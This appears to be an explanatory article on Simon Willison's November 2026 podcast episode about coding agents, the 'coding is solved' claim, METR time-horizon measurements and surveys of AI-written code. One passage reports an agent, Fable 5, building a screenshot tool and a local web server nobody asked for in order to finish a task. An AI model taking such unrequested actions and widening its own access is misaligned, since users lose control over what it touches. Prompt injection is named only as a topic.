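# Simon Willison on Lenny's Podcast: "Coding is solved—now what do we do?"

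## The episode and the ideas it assumes

*Coding is solved—now what do we do?* is an episode of Lenny's Podcast, an interview show about making software products. In it, the programmer Simon Willison discusses what AI has done to software engineering. Willison and the host, Lenny Rachitsky, recorded the conversation on 16 November 2026, and Rachitsky published the 74-minute episode on 29 November. In *Lenny's Podcast*, a short post on his blog, Willison (2026) says the episode is about the changes of the past twelve months, which he attributes to the widespread adoption of coding agents. These are programs that use an AI model to write, run and correct software with little help from a person.

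Willison has been a professional software engineer for 27 years and thinks the last twelve months have changed the work more than all the years before them combined, according to the show notes for *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026). He co-created Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, in 2004, and made Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, in 2017. *Nominee for 2022 Python Software Foundation Board Election* (Willison, 2022) gives both dates. He has blogged since 2002, and much of his blog is now about AI models and their security.

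Willison also discloses his ties to the industry in *About me*. He states that he has taken no money from companies that sell language models, except when OpenAI paid for his time at a preview of GPT-5. He often gets early access to new models, with free credits to use them, and he works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI research lab. This background makes him a good source on what the tools do for an expert who uses them constantly, but a less reliable one on what they do for an average engineer at an average company. Several of the episode's claims depend on that difference.

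Rachitsky once led work on growth, quality and community at Airbnb, according to a16z's short biography *Lenny Rachitsky*. He now runs a newsletter with over a million subscribers, which he discusses in *How I built a 1M+ subscriber newsletter and top 10 tech podcast*. First Round Review's profile *Reluctantly Influential* puts the podcast at 100,000 to 200,000 downloads an episode. Many of the listeners are product managers, who decide what a piece of software should do and have traditionally depended on engineers to write it. For them, "now what do we do?" is a practical question. Rachitsky also invests in start-ups and, according to the show notes, may hold stakes in the companies discussed.

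In those notes Rachitsky lists six subjects:

- predictions for 2027, and how earlier ones turned out
- "AI mania", a state of being unable to put the AI down, which Willison says he is in
- "deep blue", the distress of engineers and mathematicians who watch AI do their work
- making games with AI
- why Willison now thinks prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, may be solved
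- why every engineer now needs a co-founder who does marketing

The index in Willison's post has 19 entries and covers a wider range of topics, including robots, the hunt for a mysterious beep, and the time OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What a coding agent does

Every coding agent is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Willison's *How coding agents work* begins with the example "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Larger models with more training can continue harder sentences. If the text introduces a Python function that downloads a file, the most likely continuation is the function's code, so a model that continues text can also write programs. The model works on numbers, so software first converts the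 text into integers called tokens. The companies that run the models charge by the token.

An LLM keeps no memory between requests. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages only because its software resends the whole conversation with each new one.

On its own, an LLM can only produce text. A coding agent adds an ordinary program around it, which Willison calls the harness. Hidden instructions at the start of the conversation list the available tools, such as saving a file or running a command, and the text that triggers each one. When the model outputs that text, the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Willison's definition in *What is agentic engineering?* describes this process: agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The best-known coding agents are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's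 Codex.

In a simple example of the loop, a programmer asks for a function that gives the number of days in any month of any year, and supplies some tests. The model produces a function along with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, and one fails because the function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year and so returns 29 for February 1900 instead of 28. The failure message becomes part of the text the model has to continue, and the likely continuation is a diagnosis and a corrected function that counts century years as leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The harness runs the tests again, they pass, and the loop ends without the programmer having done anything since the first request.

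Before agents, the programmer was part of that loop, copying code out of a chatbot, running it and pasting the error back in. Willison thinks agents' ability to run code makes the whole practice possible, because code that nobody has run is of limited value. He estimates that a basic tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code, although a good one takes much more work. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model, particularly from "reasoning", the text that newer models generate to work through a problem before they answer. Willison finds reasoning especially useful for tracing bugs.

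The loop also suggests why programmers encountered all this before lawyers did. Code either works or it doesn't, as Willison told Rachitsky in an earlier conversation, whereas it takes an expert to judge a legal filing. He allowed for a few subtle hidden bugs, and the toy example could contain one. If the programmer's tests had left out the year 1900, the loop would have stopped one step sooner, with every test passing and the mistake still in the program.

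### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

Willison has tried to keep separate names for the very different ways people use coding agents. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for having an LLM write software while you "forget that the code even exists". You ask for something, try it, and ask again if it's wrong. Many people have since used the term for any programming with AI. Willison thinks this is a mistake because it leaves no word for unreviewed, prototype-quality code.

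He calls the professional version "agentic engineering". *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison, 2026) defines it as building software with agents that can test their own code and improve it without turn-by-turn guidance. In *An AI state of the union* (Lenny's Newsletter, 2026), the transcript of his first appearance on the podcast, he describes professional engineers producing code fit for real users "that they've reviewed and they've checked all of the details of". By his rule, you can vibe code as much as you like if a bug can harm only you, but you should stop and think once other people depend on the software. He admits that knowing which case you are in is itself an expert skill.

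That distinction was clear in early April, but by May it had started to blur. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for software that others will use. He expects Claude Code to get routine jobs right, such as a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. He compares this to relying on another team in a large company, where you read their documentation, use what they built, and look at their code only when something breaks. But unlike a team, Claude Code has no reputation to lose, and he worries that each unchecked success makes misplaced trust more likely later.

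So reading every line no longer separates agentic engineering from vibe coding, at least in Willison's own work. The remaining difference is that agentic engineers take responsibility for the result. They understand security, performance and maintenance well enough to decide what needs checking, while a vibe coder may not realize that anything does.

### Where "coding is solved" comes from

The phrase "coding is solved" goes back to an earlier guest, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic. Stellar Moments' *Head of Claude Code* (2026), a summary of his appearance, gives the interview's date as 19 February 2026. The episode's official page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, has the subtitle "What happens after coding is solved", though its description puts "solved" in quotation marks.

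In February, Cherny qualified his claim in two ways, calling coding "largely solved—at least for the kind of programming that I do". This wording appears in an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis and in weihaoqu's notes on the interview, *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. Almost immediately, he made a bolder claim, calling coding "pretty much solved" and saying he expected the same for every kind of codebase over the next few months.

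Cherny based the modest claim on his own work. He had not edited a line by hand since November 2025, and he was shipping 10 to 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day. Yet he still looked at the code. In the Versolexis transcript he doubts that anyone can be "totally hands-off" yet, and explains that at Anthropic Claude reviews every pull request and then a person does. He makes an exception for prototypes that will never run anywhere. So by "solved" Cherny meant that the machine writes the code, not that people can stop checking it.

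The kind of programming Cherny does also matters. He was working on a product about a year old, at the company that makes the model, and he has an obvious interest in the product's success. A bank with thirty years of software is in a different position, and he offered a forecast for that case but no evidence.

The claim soon lost its qualifications. The next day the author and former IT manager Ben Wilson posted an enthusiastic response, *Coding Is Solved. Now What?* (Wilson, 2026), which quotes "largely solved" without the second half of the sentence and drops "largely" from the headline. By September the phrase was familiar enough to attract critics. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) blames "token sellers" for it and argues that code is a by-product of working out what one wants, and that nobody can hand that understanding over to an AI. The essay reached second place on the programmers'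 forum Hacker News and drew 476 comments in three days.

Ewerlöf adopted AI tools early, has built some, and doesn't oppose them. The essay accepts three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, software for personal use, and a cyberattack, where the risk falls on someone else. The first two are close to what Cherny and Willison allow. The main disagreement is over the quality of the code LLMs write. Ewerlöf thinks anyone who believes LLMs write decent code doesn't understand how code works. In January, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that within the year nobody would be able to deny that LLMs write good code.

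In November, Rachitsky asked Willison whether the world will still need experienced engineers. In the answer he quoted on his blog, Willison lists what engineers are responsible for, from knowing what is possible and worth building to making it fast and secure, and says that only "the ability to sit down and type out the code" is fading. He adds that he has trouble imagining someone without technical skill producing software good enough for other people to use. His claim is much narrower than the episode's title, since it implies that at most the typing is solved. He had been saying as much since January, when he forecast that within six years paid typing of code would become obsolete, as punch cards did, while software engineering would remain "an enormous career".

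### The April episode and its three predictions

The November conversation followed an earlier episode with Willison, which came out on 2 April 2026 and ran for an hour and forty minutes. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026) records its main points. Willison argued that new models in November 2025 had brought an "inflection point", after which coding agents did what he asked almost every time. He estimated that he no longer typed about 95% of the code he produced. He described the "dark factory", a way of working in which people neither write nor read the code, and which the security company StrongDM was already trying out. He thought that because code was now so quick to produce, the hard part had become testing whether an idea was any good. He also said that running four agents at once left him worn out by eleven in the morning.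 He and Rachitsky discussed prompt injection too, which he considered still unsolved. A 48-second clip of the conversation drew more than 1.1 million views, as Willison (2026) noted with some amusement the following day.

In November, Rachitsky and Willison went back over three predictions. For the first, Rachitsky had asked in April when AI would be writing all the code for half the world's engineers. Willison changed "all" to 95% and said it could happen by the end of the year. In November he said it had happened, at least among the engineers he can observe. The second prediction was that mid-career engineers were in the most trouble. Willison had picked up this theory from a meeting held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, and even then had called it an open question. He is now unsure of it and thinks junior engineers may be worse off.

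The third was about the kākāpō, a flightless, nocturnal parrot from New Zealand that breeds only when the rimu trees fruit heavily. About 250 were left at the start of 2026. Willison had predicted an outstanding breeding season on another podcast in January, to cheer everyone up after a discussion of the dread many programmers were feeling. By April he was reporting chicks. The prediction was fairly safe, since New Zealand's Department of Conservation had been preparing for a possible record since the previous June, according to its *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025). The department's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026) gives a final count of 90 chicks, a record for a single season, which brought the population to 325. Higher figures from the spring, such as the 105 hatchlings in Live Science's *World's fattest parrot* (2026), include chicks that died before reaching 150 days,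 the age at which they are added to the official count.

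## How coding agents became dependable in a year

In April 2026, Willison described one inflection point, meaning a model release after which something that mostly failed mostly works. By that November, he counted three. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), which grew out of a conference talk, dates the first to November 2025, when coding agents became dependable. The second came in June and July 2026, with models that can solve a problem by persisting at it, and the third came that autumn, in 3D modelling and games. The first two best explain why people came to call coding solved.

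### The November 2025 models

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, but Willison did not use it as his main tool for the next nine months because he had to correct it so often that it wasn't clearly saving him time. On 24 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly solved most of the coding problems he met in a normal day, faster than he could solve them himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, made Codex similarly reliable. Many programmers spent the December holidays playing with the new tools, and by January they were ready to use them at work.

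In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), the notes to a September talk, he calls Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements that happened to cross "an invisible line". The improvement changed his working day but was barely visible in his favourite test. For a couple of years he has asked new models for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, written as code. Opus 4.5 could not really draw the bicycle, and GPT-5.1's frame was broken too.

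A small improvement could matter so much partly because an agent does a job as a chain of steps, such as finding the right file, reading it, changing a function and running a command. If a single wrong step ruins the job, and each step has the same chance of going right whatever happened before, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. With 50 steps, raising the chance for each step from 98% to 99.8% raises the chance for the whole job from 36% (0.98 to the power of 50) to 90%.

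| Steps in the job | Job succeeds at 98% per step | Job succeeds at 99.8% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

The two agents would look almost the same to somebody watching single steps, but on 50-step jobs the first fails about two times in three and the second one time in ten. The percentages are illustrative, and real steps are not all equally hard, but any long chain of steps magnifies small differences in this way. The bottom row also shows why the problem never quite goes away. As people hand over longer jobs, the agent needs a higher success rate per step to remain dependable.

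This calculation is too pessimistic for a coding agent, though, because the agent can recover from most wrong steps by running the code, reading the error message and trying again. Suppose the tests catch nine out of ten wrong steps, and the agent redoes each of those until the tests pass. Only about 0.2% of steps now go wrong unnoticed, so an agent that gets 98% of steps right completes the 50-step job correctly about 90% of the time. Without the tests, its error rate would have to be ten times lower to achieve the same result. A better model makes fewer mistakes and is also better at diagnosing the ones that the tests reveal.

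This can fail when tests have gaps, as in the leap-year example. It can also fail because mistakes are often connected. An agent that misreads the request at the start can spend the next 49 steps building the wrong thing, and if it also writes the tests, they may contain the same misreading.

### Fable-class models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, which it says performs as well as Mythos but has much stricter guardrails. Willison used it for about five and a half hours that day. He calls it slow and expensive in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), but says he had trouble finding tasks it couldn't do. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model that amounted to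 a ban, and users did not regain access until 1 July.

Willison uses the term "Fable-class" for models that can solve your problem "with brute force" if you can define a goal and provide the necessary tools. He includes Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 (which he thinks of as "cheap Fable") and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and thinks Google's Gemini 4 Neon may qualify. He now expects any leading AI company to offer a model at least this capable.

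The 2025 models had become good at solving ordinary problems. Fable-class models are interesting for what they do when the obvious approach fails, or when they have no way to check whether they have succeeded. Willison's first example, in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026), is a bug so small that many programmers would have ignored it. While working on his project Datasette Agent, he noticed an unwanted horizontal scrollbar under a text box in Safari. He took a screenshot and asked the model to help fix it.

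A stray scrollbar is awkward for a coding agent because it causes no crash or error message, and running the code and reading the text output doesn't reveal it. Fable 5 made its own screenshot tool, using a Python library that gives access to the Mac's graphics system, and set up a small web server on Willison's machine to log information from the page in the browser. It could then make a change, check the result and try again. Willison had asked for neither tool. He writes that the model knows "a whole lot of tricks" and will use pretty much any of them to reach its goal.

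The agent built a lot of tooling to deal with one scrollbar. That persistence raises the token bill, so a problem an agent can solve may not be worth giving to it. An agent that builds whatever it needs to finish a task also raises questions about what it should have access to.

### Finding a beep with five microphones

The mysterious beep in the episode's index is a better test of the definition because it was not a software problem. Something had started to beep in a room of Willison's house full of boxes he never unpacked after his last move. The beeps were too infrequent for him to track down by ear, and he did not want to open every box. *Locating the source of a mysterious beep with Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes how he had Claude Code build a system that listened through two iPads, a phone and two laptops at once. The system located the sound to within about 40 cm, and in the boxes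 at that spot he found an ancient carbon monoxide detector that needed new batteries.

The method works because sound is slow. It travels at about 343 metres a second, so it takes about 1.2 milliseconds to cover 40 cm, and a computer can easily measure an interval that short in a recording. Say the detector is 1 metre from a laptop and 2.4 metres from an iPad. The beep reaches the laptop after 2.9 milliseconds and the iPad after 7.0. Nobody knows when the beep began, so neither travel time can be measured, but the 4.1-millisecond gap between the arrivals can, and it shows that the source is 1.4 metres closer to the laptop than to the iPad. All the places in the room that fit this difference lie along a curve. A third device gives a second curve, and the source is where the two cross. More devices settle the cases where the curves cross twice and help average out errors.

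All of this assumes that the devices' clocks are synchronized, but phone and laptop clocks aren't nearly close enough. If two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in daily life, the calculation of where the beep came from is wrong by 17 metres.

The solution is to add a second sound. When a device reports a beep, the server has one of the devices play a short chirp, then collects a recording of both sounds from every listening device. Suppose the phone plays the chirp one second after the beep, and is 2 metres from the laptop and 1.3 metres from the iPad. The two sounds are 1,002.9 milliseconds apart in the laptop's recording and 996.8 apart in the iPad's. Each interval is measured within a single recording, so the devices' clocks don't need to agree. Subtracting one interval from the other cancels the exact delay between beep and chirp and leaves 6.1 milliseconds.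 Of this, 2.0 milliseconds is because the chirp travelled farther to the laptop than to the iPad, which the server can calculate from the devices' positions. The remaining 4.1 milliseconds is the gap between the beep's arrivals at the two devices.

The server therefore has to know where the devices are. Willison had hoped they could work out their positions by playing sounds to each other, but this "didn't work particularly well". He asked instead for a "rough mode", in which he dragged icons to roughly the right places on a map and the software adjusted them. Uncertainty about those positions, along with echoes, probably explains much of the remaining 40 cm of error, since the timing can be far more precise. At 48,000 audio samples a second, a common rate, sound travels only 7 millimetres between samples.

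Willison set out the design in his first message, which he typed on his phone. A Python web app would coordinate everything, and other devices would join through a web page and listen through their browsers. He also asked whether the devices could find each other by sound. Opus 5.5 found and read *BeepBeep*, a 2007 paper by Chunyi Peng and colleagues on measuring distances with the speakers and microphones of ordinary phones, and wrote most of the system from it before anyone had run any of the code. Willison had also asked for a way to send new code to the listening devices, so that he could set them up once and leave the agent to experiment. This saved him a lot of walking between devices, because some require microphone permission again whenever a page reloads.

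Then Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and Willison switched to it. The new model could see what the running system was doing and rewrite parts of it on the spot. He sat by the laptop, discussed what was going on, asked for features, and tested the system by clapping in different parts of the room. *Tracking Down A Mystery Beep* (Papp, 2026), an article for the hardware site Hackaday, says the main lesson is that the agent could gather sound itself while it developed the software, so Willison didn't have to record anything and pass it on.

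The agent did the research, the signal processing and nearly all the typing. Willison supplied a goal that anyone could check and, more importantly, the idea of letting an agent listen through and reprogram a room full of old devices. Someone who had never built a web application would probably not have thought to ask for that. This fits what he told Rachitsky, that his engineering skills are why he can operate these tools so fast. It also suggests that "provide the necessary tools" is the harder half of his definition.

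### METR's time horizons

Willison's evidence is his own experience. The best-known attempt to measure the same change comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric called the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

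METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve gives the agent's chance of success, which is near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. In a simple form, the curve is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent's chance of success is one half.

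AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, discusses what it means for Opus 4.5 to have a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a skilled person. The agent itself may have finished in a fraction of that time.

The latest results come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published four days after Willison and Rachitsky recorded their conversation. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year.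 (Opus 4.5's figure comes from the older set of tasks, so comparing it with the 27 hours would not give the right growth rate.)

These numbers are less certain at the top of the range, according to Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated their human times instead of measuring them. The new set contains much longer tasks. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she already thought this far too cautious. The November figure is not far above 24 hours, though a harder set of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

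*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well. For now, the rate of improvement looks much better established than the current horizon.

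### Why half the time isn't "solved"

A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. Most employers would want a higher success rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, an assumption chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A model with even odds at 27 hours then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, 95% on tasks of about an hour and 25 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 16 minutes. Which of these rates counts as "solved" depends on how easily someone can spot a failure and try again. A failure in the beep finder did no harm, but one in a payroll system could.

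The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and such tasks suit AI models unusually well. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where software can tell success from failure, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting level.

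Real work includes much of both kinds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform on research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

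The averages also cover a wide range of results. Agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that coding is solved, because it describes programming done at the company that makes Codex, with the best tools available. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

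The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits the charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons expected from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam blames the selection of tasks, because a benchmark needs clear passes and failures and so leaves out the messiness of ordinary work. The exact ratios are uncertain, since Naam estimates METR's horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores, a choice critics have questioned. OpenAI's test is also strict. An agent that needs a single hint during a four-hour job presumably counts as having needed help, even though it may have saved its user hours of work.

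Naam's main point holds despite these doubts, because even the simpler comparison at 50% shows a large gap. But the internal figures also at least doubled in seven months. Neither set of numbers suggests that agents have stopped improving or that coding is solved.

### Is Fable 5.2 another inflection point?

Willison hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2, the model that finished the beep finder, is a fourth inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". The case for an inflection point is how much he is getting done. In three weeks he released three versions of Datasette and five of his command-line tool for language models, and cleared problems he had been thinking about, or avoiding, for years. The model's choices also seem to match his taste almost exactly. If it is an inflection point, he thinks the change is that Fable can build any software you can imagine and clearly describe.

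He calls that "a wild thing to say", and the claim goes well beyond his evidence. Datasette is his own project, and few people could describe what it needs as clearly. The number of releases is also a poor measure of how many faults they contain.

Andrew O'Shei, who writes about software architecture, doubts this way of counting inflection points. *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (O'Shei, 2026), a reply to Willison's talk, grants that discrete inflection points make a clean story, but argues that new models arrive every few weeks and a team that treats each improvement as a turning point will never stop rewriting its plans. O'Shei would reserve the term for changes in how people design software or what it costs to run, for instance when a capability becomes dependable enough that engineers can remove the safeguards they had built around it.

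METR's data give this objection some support. They show time horizons doubling steadily over the year, and the jumps in them don't match Willison's. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon more than twice as long, but it isn't on his list. The scale itself can also create jumps. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small improvement in a model can therefore greatly lengthen its estimated horizon. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

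Willison said that the November 2025 models were incremental. His inflection points are changes in what a person can do with a model, which can come suddenly even when the models improve steadily. Per-step reliability may rise gradually from 98% to 99.8%, but at some point along the way, delegating a job becomes less trouble than doing it yourself. That point depends on the job and the person, so a bank's engineers may reach it years after Willison did, or with a different model.

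O'Shei suggests asking which failures quietly stopped happening. Willison has a good answer for November 2025, when he no longer had to correct his agent all the time. He has so far described more output and better taste with Fable 5.2, but no particular failure that has gone away. But he had been using it for only a few weeks when he wrote, and he and many other programmers spent the December after Opus 4.5 came out finding out what that model could do.

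## How much code agents write, and how much time that saves

In April, Willison said that by the end of 2026 half of engineers could have AI write the "majority of their code", according to the machine-made transcript he posted under his username, simonw. He added that by then it will not be uncommon for an engineer to say that AI writes almost all of their code. Earlier in his answer, he lowered Rachitsky's figure of 100% to 95% and said a worldwide answer was difficult because Europeans seem more sceptical of AI than Americans. The YouTube chapter title, which Willison credits to Rachitsky's team, states the prediction more strongly, as half of all engineers having AI write 95% of their code by the end of 2026.

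These are three different forecasts. An engineer whose agent writes 60% of their code counts towards the "majority" version but not the 95% version, and "not uncommon" could mean one engineer in ten. In November, Willison judged his prediction by the strictest version, in which half of engineers have agents write 95% of their code, and decided "we're there, at least among the engineers I can observe".

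The engineers Willison can observe are an unusual group. He blogs about AI models and builds his own software with coding agents, so he probably hears mostly from people who are keen on them. Agents were writing about 95% of his own code by April, six months after he had thought a ban on typing code was crazy. Company announcements have the same bias. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström saying in February that the company's top developers had not written a line of code since December, a claim that doesn't cover its other developers.

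### What the surveys count

The best test of the prediction is a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports answers from more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, collected between May and July. On average, they estimated that 47% of the code they had produced for work in the previous month came entirely from agents, that they had written 38% with some help from AI, and that they had written 27% alone. These add up to 112% because people chose from broad bands and JetBrains used the middle of each band, so the true average for agents is probably a little lower, perhaps 42%.

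Only about 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. The survey had no band starting at 95%, but that 22% includes everyone who reached 95%, so the strict prediction was less than halfway to coming true. The "majority" version was much closer. JetBrains sorted developers into three groups by how they work. On average, agents wrote 84% of the code for the most agent-reliant 31% of developers, 40% for the middle 47%, and about 10% for the remaining 23%. The median developer therefore probably had agents write a bit less than half of their code. The answers mostly describe April to June, before Fable-class models were widely available, so that developer may well have passed half by now.

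The share of code that AI writes also depends on whether code a person writes with AI's help counts. If it does, AI was already writing more than 80% of the code for more than half of developers by the summer, since they wrote less than 20% without any AI.

The survey also helps explain why Willison sees something different. Among developers whose main tool is Codex, 42% let agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 32% of Claude Code users, about a quarter of senior developers and a smaller share of juniors. The figure is 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea but about 16% in Europe, so Willison was right to expect large differences between countries. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web software, say agents write 54–55% of their code, while C and C++ programmers still write 38% by hand. In no group in the survey do half the developers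 pass even the lower threshold of 80%. But a circle of senior web developers who all use Codex or Claude Code could easily reach that level, and Willison's circle is probably similar.

Other surveys give lower numbers. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code (code accepted into a team's shared codebase) AI wrote. According to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among people who used AI every day, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%, more than among weekly or monthly users. DX had expected a bigger increase after models like Opus 4.5, and suspects that most teams had not yet changed how they work. Rachitsky's show notes list DX as a sponsor of the November episode, though its figures give little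 support to the episode's title. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, who said AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed, meaning saved to a project's history. The developers expected that share to reach 65% by 2027.

All three figures are developers' own estimates. A figure from records is far lower. In February, METR (2026) mentioned that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored.

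| Source | Period | What it counts | Basis | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Code produced for work, written entirely by agents | Self-report | 47% |
| Sonar | 2026 survey | Committed code | Self-report | 42% |
| DX | January–March 2026 | Merged code | Self-report | 27.4% |
| METR | February 2026 | GitHub commits by Claude Code alone | Records | about 4% |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The code a developer produces includes prototypes and failed attempts that never get merged. Agents make these very quick to write, so JetBrains should get a higher number than DX even from the same people in the same month. The GitHub figure covers one agent and presumably leaves out commits that don't carry its name. It also counts a one-line fix the same as a thousand-line commit.

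A company can also truthfully announce that AI writes a very high percentage of its code while most of its engineers work much as before. Suppose one engineer on a team of ten produces 9,000 lines with an agent while the other nine write 1,000 lines each by hand. AI has written half of the team's code, but only one engineer in ten works the way Willison predicted.

### From code written to time saved

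An engineer whose agent writes 95% of the code does not finish twenty times sooner, because typing code was never most of the job. Willison made this point in April, when he said that programmers had never spent 90% of their day typing code into a computer. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on the subject, puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software. Dubach applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design for working out how much faster a whole job becomes when only one part of it speeds up:

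overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of working time spent typing code before the agent arrived, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 10, a 40-hour week contains 12 hours of typing code and 28 hours of everything else. The agent cuts the 12 hours to 1.2, so the same work takes 29.2 hours and the engineer is 1.37 times as fast. If typing takes up 60% of the week, 24 hours shrink to 2.4 and the engineer is 2.17 times as fast. These values of *f* and *s* are illustrations.

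Making the agent even faster saves little more time. Willison told Rachitsky that he could produce 10,000 lines in the time it used to take him to write a hundred, which would make *s* equal to 100. With *f* = 0.3, the overall speed-up is 1.42, and if the code appeared instantly it would be 1.43. Engineers gain much more by handing over other parts of the job, such as tracing bugs or reading documentation, which makes *f* larger. For the beep finder, the agent read the research paper as well as writing the code.

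Estimating *f* from how engineers spend their time now makes it too low, because the agent has already shortened the coding. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own staff's work, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes the coding four times as fast, the coding would have taken 16 hours without it and the whole job 20, so *f* is 0.8 and the overall speed-up is 2.5. Using coding's current share of the day, *f* = 0.5, would give a speed-up of only 1.6.

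The formula also leaves out the extra work agents create. Somebody has to write the instructions, wait for the result and check code that nobody on the team wrote. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said reviewing AI's code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. In the first example, the agent saved 10.8 hours a week. If the engineer spends 8 more hours on instructions and checking, the week's work takes 37.2 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.08. If the extra work takes more than 10.8 hours, the engineer is slower than before, even though the agent types nearly everything.

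### METR's trials

Developers can become slower in this way without noticing. METR showed this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, the developers estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in working time should come from the AI, not from developers saving it for easy tasks.

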